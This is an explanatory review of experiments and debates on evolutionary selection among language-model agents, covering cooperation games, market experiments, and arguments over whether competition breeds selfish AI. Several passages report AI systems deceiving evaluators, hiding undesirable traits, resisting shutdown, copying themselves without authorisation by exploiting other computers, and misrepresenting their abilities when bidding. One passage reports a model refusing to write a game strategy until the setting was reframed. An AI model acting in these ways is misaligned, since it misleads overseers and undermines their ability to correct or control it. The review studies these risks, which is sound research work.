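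Researchers can remove rewriting bias by having the model write all the strategies before evolution starts. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, 25 of each kind for every model and prompt style. ChatGPT-4o turned the strategies into code.

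Each agent inherited one of these three attitudes. For every match of 1,000 rounds, it drew a random strategy from the set for that attitude. The population evolved without mutation by a Moran process, which replaces one agent at a time, until all agents had the same attitude.

This design has a built-in neutral control. If scores made no difference, each attitude would take over with a probability equal to its starting share. With four agents of each kind, that probability is one third. With eight aggressive agents and two of each other kind, the aggressive attitude would take over two thirds of the time.

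Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models, using 12 agents and 500 runs per condition. The table shows how often the aggressive attitude took over under the most direct prompt and includes results from the 2025 study. In the runs with mistakes, each move had a 10% chance of being reversed.

| Model | Even start | Even start, mistakes | Aggressive majority | Aggressive majority, mistakes |
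|---|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 33% | 33% | 67% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |

Selection clearly worked against aggression when there were no mistakes. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, when most agents were aggressive, the aggressive agents initially averaged 1.32 points per round and the cooperative ones 2.19, mainly because aggressive agents got only 1 point from each other.

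Zúñiga Bolívar emphasises that when the types of agent started in equal numbers and made no mistakes, cooperative agents won most often in ten of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. But neutral agents usually cooperated almost as much, so it often mattered little which of the two won. The share of takeovers by aggressive agents is more informative, and it was below one third in all 12 combinations.

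The choice of measure also affects whether newer models seem to cope better with mistakes. Averaged over the three prompts, mistakes reduced cooperative takeovers by 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and by 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zúñiga Bolívar considers this suggestive but unconfirmed evidence of improvement. But mistakes increased aggressive takeovers by 17 points for the newer model and by 12 for the older one, which suggests that the newer model copes worse.

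Labels can also be misleading, because a population that counts as aggressive may cooperate a good deal. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and revised its own strategies, the aggressive attitude took over in 23% of runs from an even start, up from 2%. But the revised aggressive strategies earned 2.43 points per round against one another, up from 1.00, compared with 3 for full cooperation.

Willis and colleagues found that most of the models' cooperative and neutral strategies resembled tit-for-tat, which may explain why the aggressive ones usually did badly. The models also seemed to recognise the prisoner's dilemma even when the prompt disguised it as, for example, a trade negotiation. Language models can draw on what people have written about the game, whereas Axelrod's agents had to evolve reciprocity from random genomes and André and Nolfi's robots never evolved it.

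Training can also limit the variation available to selection. In one scenario that involved hiding findings from an academic colleague, Claude 3.5 Sonnet often refused to write an aggressive strategy. The refusals stopped when the researchers changed the setting to commercial engineering.

Zúñiga Bolívar suggests that training against uncooperative behaviour may explain the persistent bias, but acknowledges that the models may just have learned from similar texts about game theory. The differences between companies are also hard to interpret. In the newer experiment, a model from each company converted that company's strategies into code, so differences in coding could have contributed. Although 500 runs give a precise estimate for one set of strategies, a new set from the same model might behave differently.

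### Hundreds of agents in larger groups

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to a population of 512 users with AI assistants. Each user's genome consisted of a model (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and an attitude, either Collective or Selfish. The models had written 512 strategies in advance for each attitude and game.

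The assistants played three games of 20 rounds in groups of 4 or 64. They could see how many others had cooperated in the previous round, but not which ones. In the public goods game, the program doubled contributions and shared them among everyone. In the collective risk game, at least half the group had to contribute to prevent a disaster. In the resource game, a shared stock could grow back if players took less.

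After four games, each user compared scores with another user chosen at random and might copy that user's model and attitude. Mutation then replaced each of these with a random alternative 0.25% of the time. Without selection, about half the population would therefore be Collective in the long run. The table shows averages for the last 100 of 2,000 generations, over 100 runs. Welfare is the group's total payoff on a scale from the worst possible result to the best.

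| Game | Collective, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Selection thus worked against the Collective attitude in every case except the resource game with groups of four. Even there, it mainly favoured one model, Gemini, whose users made up 84% of the population and were split almost evenly between the two attitudes. When selection was four times as strong, 87% of users had Selfish Gemini assistants, but welfare rose to 94% because Gemini's strategies did well in small groups with either attitude.

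Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. A group of four sometimes consists entirely of Collective agents by chance, and such groups do very well. If 40% of the population is Collective, an agent in a group of four has a 6.4% chance of having only Collective partners, but in a group of 64 the chance is practically zero.

Group size also changed the incentives directly. In the public goods game, a player who contributed 1 point got back half a point in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64, so the net loss from contributing was almost twice as large in the larger groups. This could explain part of the difference without any selection between groups.

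When Willis and colleagues raised the number of games per generation from 4 to 16, the Collective share changed by no more than 2 percentage points in any game or group size. They had expected few games to preserve the variation on which group selection acts. The number of games could in principle change what selection responds to, because luck in meeting partners evens out over many games.

The imitation rule described earlier probably explains this. Users copied one another under that rule, with scores from 0 to 1 and β, the strength of selection, at 1. At that strength, the chance of copying rises almost in proportion to the difference in scores, so lucky and unlucky games largely cancel out, as they do under proportionate selection. The number of games might matter more at higher values of β, but the test with 16 games used only β = 1.

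These results seem to conflict with Zúñiga Bolívar's, but the games were very different. In a two-player game of 1,000 rounds, an agent can retaliate against a partner that defects, but in a large anonymous group it can't single out a defector. The group games also had a known last round, in which nearly all Selfish strategies defected.

### Rules that make cooperation pay

A designer can also change the rules of the game. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested several ways to do this in four games, including a prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. They told six models to maximise their own points and had every combination of them play. From the results, they calculated how the models' shares would change over 1,000 steps if users kept switching to models that scored better. The choice of model was therefore the genome, and there was no mutation.

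In the table, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Rule added to the game | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| New partners, with their own records | 0.32 | not tested |
| New partners, with their earlier partners' records too | 0.23 | not tested |

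A mediator is a third party that plays for any agent that asks it to, following a publicly known plan. In the running example, it could cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for an agent that delegates alone. Delegating then earns 3 points with a partner that also delegates and 1 point with a defector, while a defector always earns 1. If half the population delegates and pairing is random, proportionate selection raises the delegators' share to two thirds in one generation.

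A contract instead transfers points between players. Suppose both agents in the running example agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator gives the cooperator 2 points. Exploiting a cooperator now earns 2 points instead of 4, less than the 3 for mutual cooperation. A cooperator that meets a defector also gets 2, more than the 1 it would get by defecting. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the partner does.

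The models had to design the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on them. In the prisoner's dilemma, delegating to the proposed mediator was usually a Nash equilibrium. The group often needed only one good proposal.

Selection raised cooperation partly by removing models that played badly. GPT-4o sometimes recognised the best move but chose at random to "stay unpredictable", and it often failed to delegate. Rankings could also change as the population changed. In the public goods game with contracts, the open-weight model Qwen3-30B ranked second when all models were equally common, but second from last once the population had adapted.

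Reputation worked less well. The models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record. They also did slightly worse when they could see the records of a partner's earlier partners. In Vallinder and Hughes's donor game, by contrast, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated less when it had less of this information. The models and games differed, so it isn't clear what explains the disagreement. Tewolde and colleagues could not test reputation under selection because their method needs a separate score for each combination of models, and when partners change, an agent's score also depends on whom those partners met before.

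Without an added rule, every model except GPT-4o defected almost all the time in a one-off game with instructions to maximise points. When models did cooperate, the reasoning they wrote beforehand usually mentioned their own gain. Selection under these rules favours agents that recognise when cooperation benefits them, which is different from favouring unselfish agents.

### A single run with mate choice

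*The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) compared survival pressure with competition for mates. In the survival experiments, 16 agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet gathered food on a grid, lost a set amount of food each turn, and could trade or attack. Trades peaked at 29 when the loss was 5 units per turn, compared with 11 and 12 in two runs at 2 units and 8 in one run at 7 units.

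In the mate-choice experiment, some agents proposed reproduction and others accepted or refused. No agent attacked another, compared with 76 attacks in a survival run with the same food cost. Pasichnyk concludes that mate choice eliminated aggression, but the evidence is a single run. That run also had a smaller grid, 40 turns instead of 60, and extra actions for communicating and reproducing, any of which could have reduced fighting.

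The experiment also provides little evidence about evolution. Only three offspring were born, and they inherited physical attributes such as strength and speed, while the same unchanged model made all the decisions. The comparison mostly shows how one model behaved under two sets of rules.

### Separating selection from rewriting and training

The studies differ in which causes they can rule out:

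| Study | Could rewriting be biased? | What shows the effect of selection? |
|---|---|---|
| Suzuki and Arita | yes | nothing separates it from rewriting |
| Vallinder and Hughes | yes | survivors' donations compared with the others', only roughly |
| Willis and colleagues (2025) and Zúñiga Bolívar | no, copies are exact | takeovers compared with starting shares |
| Willis and colleagues (2026) | no, replacements are random | Collective share compared with 50% |
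| Tewolde and colleagues | no, there is no mutation | payoffs before and after selection |
| Pasichnyk | no strategies to rewrite | nothing, since behaviour isn't inherited |

Training is harder to rule out because it shapes the strategies that agents start with, how they interpret an instruction and how they rewrite a text. Selection can therefore choose only among strategies that the models have already shaped. In the 2026 study of larger groups, for example, Collective strategies for the public goods game cooperated in 68% of possible situations when Claude wrote them, but in 39% when Gemini did.

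Two controls would help separate the possible causes of rising donations in the donor game. The first is to choose the six survivors at random, a neutral control already used in a market experiment covered in the next section. If donations still rose, selection could not be the reason. The second is to shuffle the scores that newcomers see, which would show whether they were copying high-scoring strategies or just becoming more generous each time they rewrote a strategy.

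A designer could also have one model play and another rewrite its strategies. If Claude agents stopped becoming more generous when GPT-4o rewrote their strategies, Claude's rewriting would be the likely cause of the earlier increase. If they continued, the cause would more likely be how Claude plays or which of its strategies survive, and the run with random survivors could distinguish between those two.

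## When competition, not a designer, sets the criterion

In the language model experiments, a researcher decided which agents to copy and why. Outside the laboratory, companies adapt the AI systems that sell, armies keep the ones that work, and users stop using the others. Each applies a criterion, but nobody chooses the overall result. If this process selects AI systems much as a designer's program does, it could favour exploitation without anyone intending it.

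### Hendrycks's argument

The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks made this case in 2023. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, summarise his argument before criticising it. It starts from three conditions for natural selection that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970, none of which mentions genes. Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet them all:

- **Variation:** many AI systems exist, and different users adapt them to different purposes.
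- **Heredity:** developers build new systems by copying, modifying or imitating earlier ones.
- **Differential success:** some systems spread widely, while others fall out of use.

Competition favours AI systems that act without waiting for human approval. A company that uses them can work faster and more cheaply than one that checks every decision, so its rivals come under pressure to hand over control too. Competition also favours agents with weak constraints. Hendrycks compares an agent that never breaks the law with one that only avoids getting caught. The second has more options, so it will tend to do better. Even if some developers build scrupulous agents, developers of less scrupulous ones can outcompete them.

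Hendrycks concludes that the most successful AI systems will probably be selfish. He means that they spread at others' expense, whether or not they intend to, like the defectors in the running game. An agent might spread because it is hard to switch off, seems more useful than it is, or gathers resources. Selection could also work quickly, since a generation of AI systems can be far shorter than a human one.

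Relatedness and reciprocity can protect altruists in nature, but Hendrycks doubts that they would protect people. AI systems are not related to people, and a system that surpassed people at everything would gain little from their help in return.

Suppose an AI system plays the running game with its user, giving up 1 unit of payoff to provide a benefit of 3. If the user's benefit has no effect on how widely the system spreads, systems that help will lose to those that don't. But satisfied users may bring more business. If a fraction *s* of the benefit returns to the system in this way, helping benefits the system when 3*s* is greater than 1, which requires *s* to exceed one third. Competition can therefore favour helpful systems, but only if enough of what people gain or lose affects which systems they keep. Harm that users don't notice, or that falls on someone else, doesn't change the system's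 success.

### Breeding compared with blind selection

Philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but don't think selfishness follows. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Wild animals competing for food meet them, and so do spaniels whose owners decide which ones breed. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive dogs or keeping them from reproducing.

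Hendrycks treats the difference between natural and artificial selection as of little theoretical importance. Boudry and Friederich reply that it matters a great deal for predicting which traits will evolve. They accuse him of using a broad definition of selection to show that it applies to AI, then relying on the narrower idea of blind selection to predict selfishness.

Boudry and Friederich also draw on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's view that a process can be more or less Darwinian. Developers borrow from competitors, so lineages merge instead of staying separate, and they often make large changes whose effects they can partly foresee. Above all, people decide which systems to build, release and withdraw, so Boudry and Friederich think AI development is closer to domestication than to evolution in the wild. They think domesticated systems could still be dangerous, since an army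 could select AI systems for lethality just as people have bred dogs to fight.

Market competition doesn't change Boudry and Friederich's conclusion. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it and accidents damage an airline's reputation. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie, for example, exposed security failures and contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich say nuclear power also became safer, despite early predictions that competition would erode standards.

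Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two important differences between AI and nuclear reactors. AI has so many uses that regulators can't concentrate on a few well-understood failures, as they can with a reactor. Developers also understand the inner workings of AI systems poorly. They answer this second point by noting that farmers bred plants and animals successfully long before anyone knew about DNA, although breeding sometimes went wrong, as when potatoes turned poisonous.

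The hens are harder to reconcile with the argument, because breeders who chose the best layers bred birds that killed their cage-mates. Breeders who control reproduction can set the criterion for selection, but that criterion may not produce what they wanted. The comparison with airlines also works best for harms as visible as a crash. Domestication therefore gives good reason to doubt that selfishness is inevitable, but weaker reason to expect competition to prevent it.

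An AI system that understands how people select it might also hide its undesirable traits. Boudry and Friederich object that a system with a selfish motive for hiding must already be selfish, so hiding can't explain where the selfishness came from. They say natural selection would be responsible only if deception increased over many generations without designers successfully selecting against it, and they know of no compelling reason to expect that.

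They do agree with Hendrycks about one situation. If AI systems began copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power or money, they would resemble domestic animals gone feral. Selection could then favour systems that resisted being switched off. Even then, selection might not be blind, because sufficiently intelligent systems could plan their own development.

### The 2026 exchange

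In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they recommend keeping the reproduction of AI systems under complete, centralised human control.

In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry equates the breeder scenarios with domestication and the ecosystem scenarios with going feral. He points out that developers who improve models or prompts by repeatedly varying and selecting them still set the benchmarks and control the copying. In a commentary in the journal that published the original paper, he agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but called the paper's assessment of how near this danger is "overstated".

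Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, argue that even breeding under human control can go wrong. As AI systems become more complex, people have to judge them by their observed behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to detect. A system that fails disastrously once in 10,000 uses has about a 90% chance of passing all 1,000 tests in a trial. A breeder comparing it with a perfectly safe system would usually see no difference in safety, and might choose the dangerous one for a small advantage in another trait.

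They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or did so without authorisation by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that these abilities did not result from evolution, but think the abilities could allow a transition to an ecosystem scenario. For that transition to happen, the copies would also have to differ in heritable ways that affected how well they spread, and people would have to fail to remove them.

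Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but disagree about how close it is. Müller and colleagues appeal to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. This supports acting early but doesn't settle how soon the danger might arrive. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, say that regulators need a measurable way to tell when an AI deployment has become evolvable enough to require controls. They propose assessing the whole system around a model, because a model that can't evolve alone may be part of a system that can.

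### AI systems that design their successors

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models a future in which AI systems design their successors while people decide how much computing power each system's descendants receive. People would still control selection, as animal breeders do, but they would no longer design the variants being selected.

Biological mutations are mostly small, and later ones can reverse them. An AI system, by contrast, could design a successor that has little in common with it. Harris represents the possible programs as an infinite tree in which evolution never returns to an earlier program. If *yₘ*(*t*) is the amount of program *m* in generation *t*, the next generation contains

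*yₙ*(*t* + 1) = Σₘ *Qₙₘ* *fₘ* *yₘ*(*t*)

of program *n*. Here *Qₙₘ* is the probability that program *m* designs program *n*, and *fₘ* is the computing power that people allocate to *m*'s descendants. This allocation is the program's fitness.

A program's long-run success depends on its whole lineage. Suppose people allocate enough resources for program A to have 3 direct descendants, but for each later program in its lineage to have only 1. They allocate enough for program B to have 1 direct descendant, but for each later program in its lineage to have 2. In the first generation, A's lineage is three times as large as B's. By the third, B's lineage is ahead by 4 to 3, and it continues to double each generation while A's stays the same size.

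Harris measures this with a lineage exponent, the average growth factor per generation over the long run. This exponent is 1 for A and 2 for B. A program with a lower exponent than the population as a whole may do well for a while, but its descendants eventually become a negligible share of the population.

The first result is that fitness need not increase. If every program designs a single successor that is slightly worse than itself, average fitness falls no matter how carefully people allocate computing power, because they can choose only among the programs that the AI systems propose.

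Harris then looks for conditions that prevent this. The weaker condition is that every program has at least a fixed probability, η, of designing a successor as fit as itself. The long-run growth factor then can't fall below η times the highest reachable fitness, but average fitness can still fluctuate indefinitely.

The stronger condition, η-locking, requires every program to have at least probability η of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which can produce only more copies of itself. Under this condition, if fitness has an upper limit, average fitness converges to the highest reachable level.

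For example, suppose a program with fitness 2 produces a locked copy 10% of the time and otherwise designs programs with fitness 1, whose descendants also have fitness 1. The locked copies start as 10% of the next generation. Because they double each generation while the other programs only replace themselves, they make up 64% of the population after five generations and 98% after ten. Some evolutionary algorithms similarly protect good solutions by carrying their best agents over unchanged.

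If fitness has no upper limit, a new program can be so successful that its lineage outweighs everything before it, even if most of its immediate successors are useless. A large share of the population can then repeatedly have low fitness, even as average fitness reaches ever higher peaks.

### When evaluators reward deception

High fitness doesn't guarantee that programs are useful to people. Harris shows that if there is locking, fitness is limited, and average usefulness depends smoothly on fitness and stays within limits, then expected usefulness settles at the level that goes with the highest fitness, but that level could be low. The result also gives no protection if a single bad program could do unlimited harm, because even a tiny share of such programs might outweigh the benefits of all the others.

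In Harris's model of deception, a program's fitness is the sum of what it gains from real capability and what it gains from misleading the people who evaluate it. A program that gets 8 units for capability and none for deception therefore loses to one that gets 7 for capability and 3 for deception. The model assumes that capability and deception are inherited independently and that neither limits the other, so with locking and an upper limit on fitness, evolution drives both to their highest reachable levels.

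This result follows fairly directly from the assumptions, so it shows how the risk could arise, not how likely it is. It still weakens Boudry and Friederich's objection that deception presupposes selfishness. In Harris's model, misleading behaviour spreads because evaluators reward it, and a program can inherit it without having a selfish aim. But if evaluators caught deception often enough to lower a deceptive program's average fitness, selection would favour honesty.

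Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of human judgement. Programs would then no longer gain an advantage by deceiving human evaluators, although they might still find ways to score well without doing what the designer wanted.

Programs in the model can't communicate, combine their designs, or adjust how they design successors in response to people or other programs. The model therefore can't show whether programs would cooperate with one another or learn to anticipate what the evaluators want.

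### A market that charged by the word

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* that an objective criterion can still have side effects. Each run of their experiment had 20 language model agents and lasted 25 rounds. In every round, all the agents received the same arithmetic problem, which combined two multiplications of five-digit numbers. They all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before its task.

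Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for submitting any answer. One market fined them 500 for a wrong answer. The other did not fine errors but charged 1 unit for each token (a word or part of a word) of output. Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. To replace each one, the program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the model rewrite that survivor's prompt.

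Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral control without payments or bankruptcies. In each round, the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen ones. The table shows averages over ten runs of each condition.

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens, first round | Tokens, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
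| Charge per token | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral control | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The fine produced prompts with instructions such as "Double-check your calculations", while the charge produced prompts such as "You are a silent calculator". The agents had no memory and received no feedback, and neither they nor the model that rewrote their prompts knew how the market paid them. Unlike the newcomers in the donor game, who saw the survivors' scores, these agents could not have worked out what would pay.

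### Why accuracy collapsed

The token charge reduced accuracy, even though wrong answers carried no extra charge, because the model usually got more problems right when it wrote out its working. Accuracy and token use were what biologists call correlated traits, which tend to change together. Their correlation across 1,751 agents was 0.82. It was almost as high in the neutral control, so the markets did not create it.

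The Price equation shows how selection on one trait changes another. Suppose half the agents write out their working and get 80% of the problems right, while the other half guess and get 20% right. Average accuracy is 50%. If the charge leaves careful agents with 0.5 offspring on average and guessers with 1.5, the covariance between fitness and accuracy is −0.15, so average accuracy falls to 35% in one generation, even though accuracy isn't part of the payment rule.

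The prices made careful work especially difficult. An agent broke even only if it used 100 tokens or fewer, about a third of what the first agents used. An agent that wrote 443 tokens, the final average when wrong answers were fined, would have gone bankrupt in the third round of the token market. The experiment clearly shows that correlated traits can evolve, but a charge that allowed careful work might have had a much smaller effect.

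Charging for both errors and tokens might have protected accuracy. At the existing prices for both, an agent that matched the accuracy market's final averages would lose 373 units per round, while one that matched the token market's would lose 510. The accurate agent would last longer, though neither could make a profit. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing markets with mixed incentives but did not run any.

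### What the neutral control adds

Accuracy rose from 37% to 94% with selection, but it also rose from 38% to 67% in the neutral control. The control's rise was not statistically significant after Pilgrim and colleagues corrected for multiple tests, but it was large, and ten runs can't rule out that the model's rewrites tended to make prompts more careful even without selection. Selection did have an effect, since the final accuracy of 94% was significantly higher than the control's 67%. The rise in token use under the fine did not differ significantly from the control.

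The evidence for selection is stronger in the token market, where accuracy ended 57 percentage points lower than in the control. Both conditions replaced about two agents per round, so the number of rewrites can't explain the gap. In eight of the ten token-market runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the control.

The market with fines replaced only 0.74 agents per round on average. If rewriting tended to improve accuracy, it had fewer chances to do so in this market than in the control. The comparison with the control may therefore understate how much selection contributed to the final 94%.

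Pilgrim and colleagues say that agents with low costs and useless answers resemble the selfish ones that Hendrycks describes. But the experiment tested unpriced side effects, not selfishness as in the running game. The agents did not trade or communicate, and no agent could lower another's earnings. A wrong answer would have harmed a customer, but the simulated market had no customers who could complain or go elsewhere. The result is most relevant to work whose quality buyers can't or don't check.

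Eating eggs helped the beetles meet their target for low numbers, but in the token market the harm came from a trait that the criterion did not measure. A designer can look for such problems by tracking traits that the criterion leaves out and comparing them with the same traits in a neutral control.

### Competition without selection among agents

Competition can also change agents without selection among them. Pilgrim and colleagues mention a 2025 experiment in which Batu El and James Zou fine-tuned language models, meaning they trained existing models further, to win an audience's approval in a competitive setting. The fine-tuning also increased the models' harmful behaviour. This may be another case of traits that change together, but the changes came from training, not from some agents leaving more copies than others.

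In a 2026 experiment by Zonghao Ying and colleagues, agents that bid against one another for contracts learned to win more of them by misrepresenting their abilities. Each agent adapted individually, reflecting on its own experience and rewriting its own instructions. Ying and colleagues describe the agents as evolving, but the process did not require removing any agents or copying successful ones.

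If deception spreads by selection, a designer can slow it by not copying deceptive agents. That would not be enough in Ying and colleagues' bidding arena, where an honest agent could become deceptive during its lifetime. The designer would also have to make deception unprofitable, for example by checking whether the winning bidder can do what it promised.
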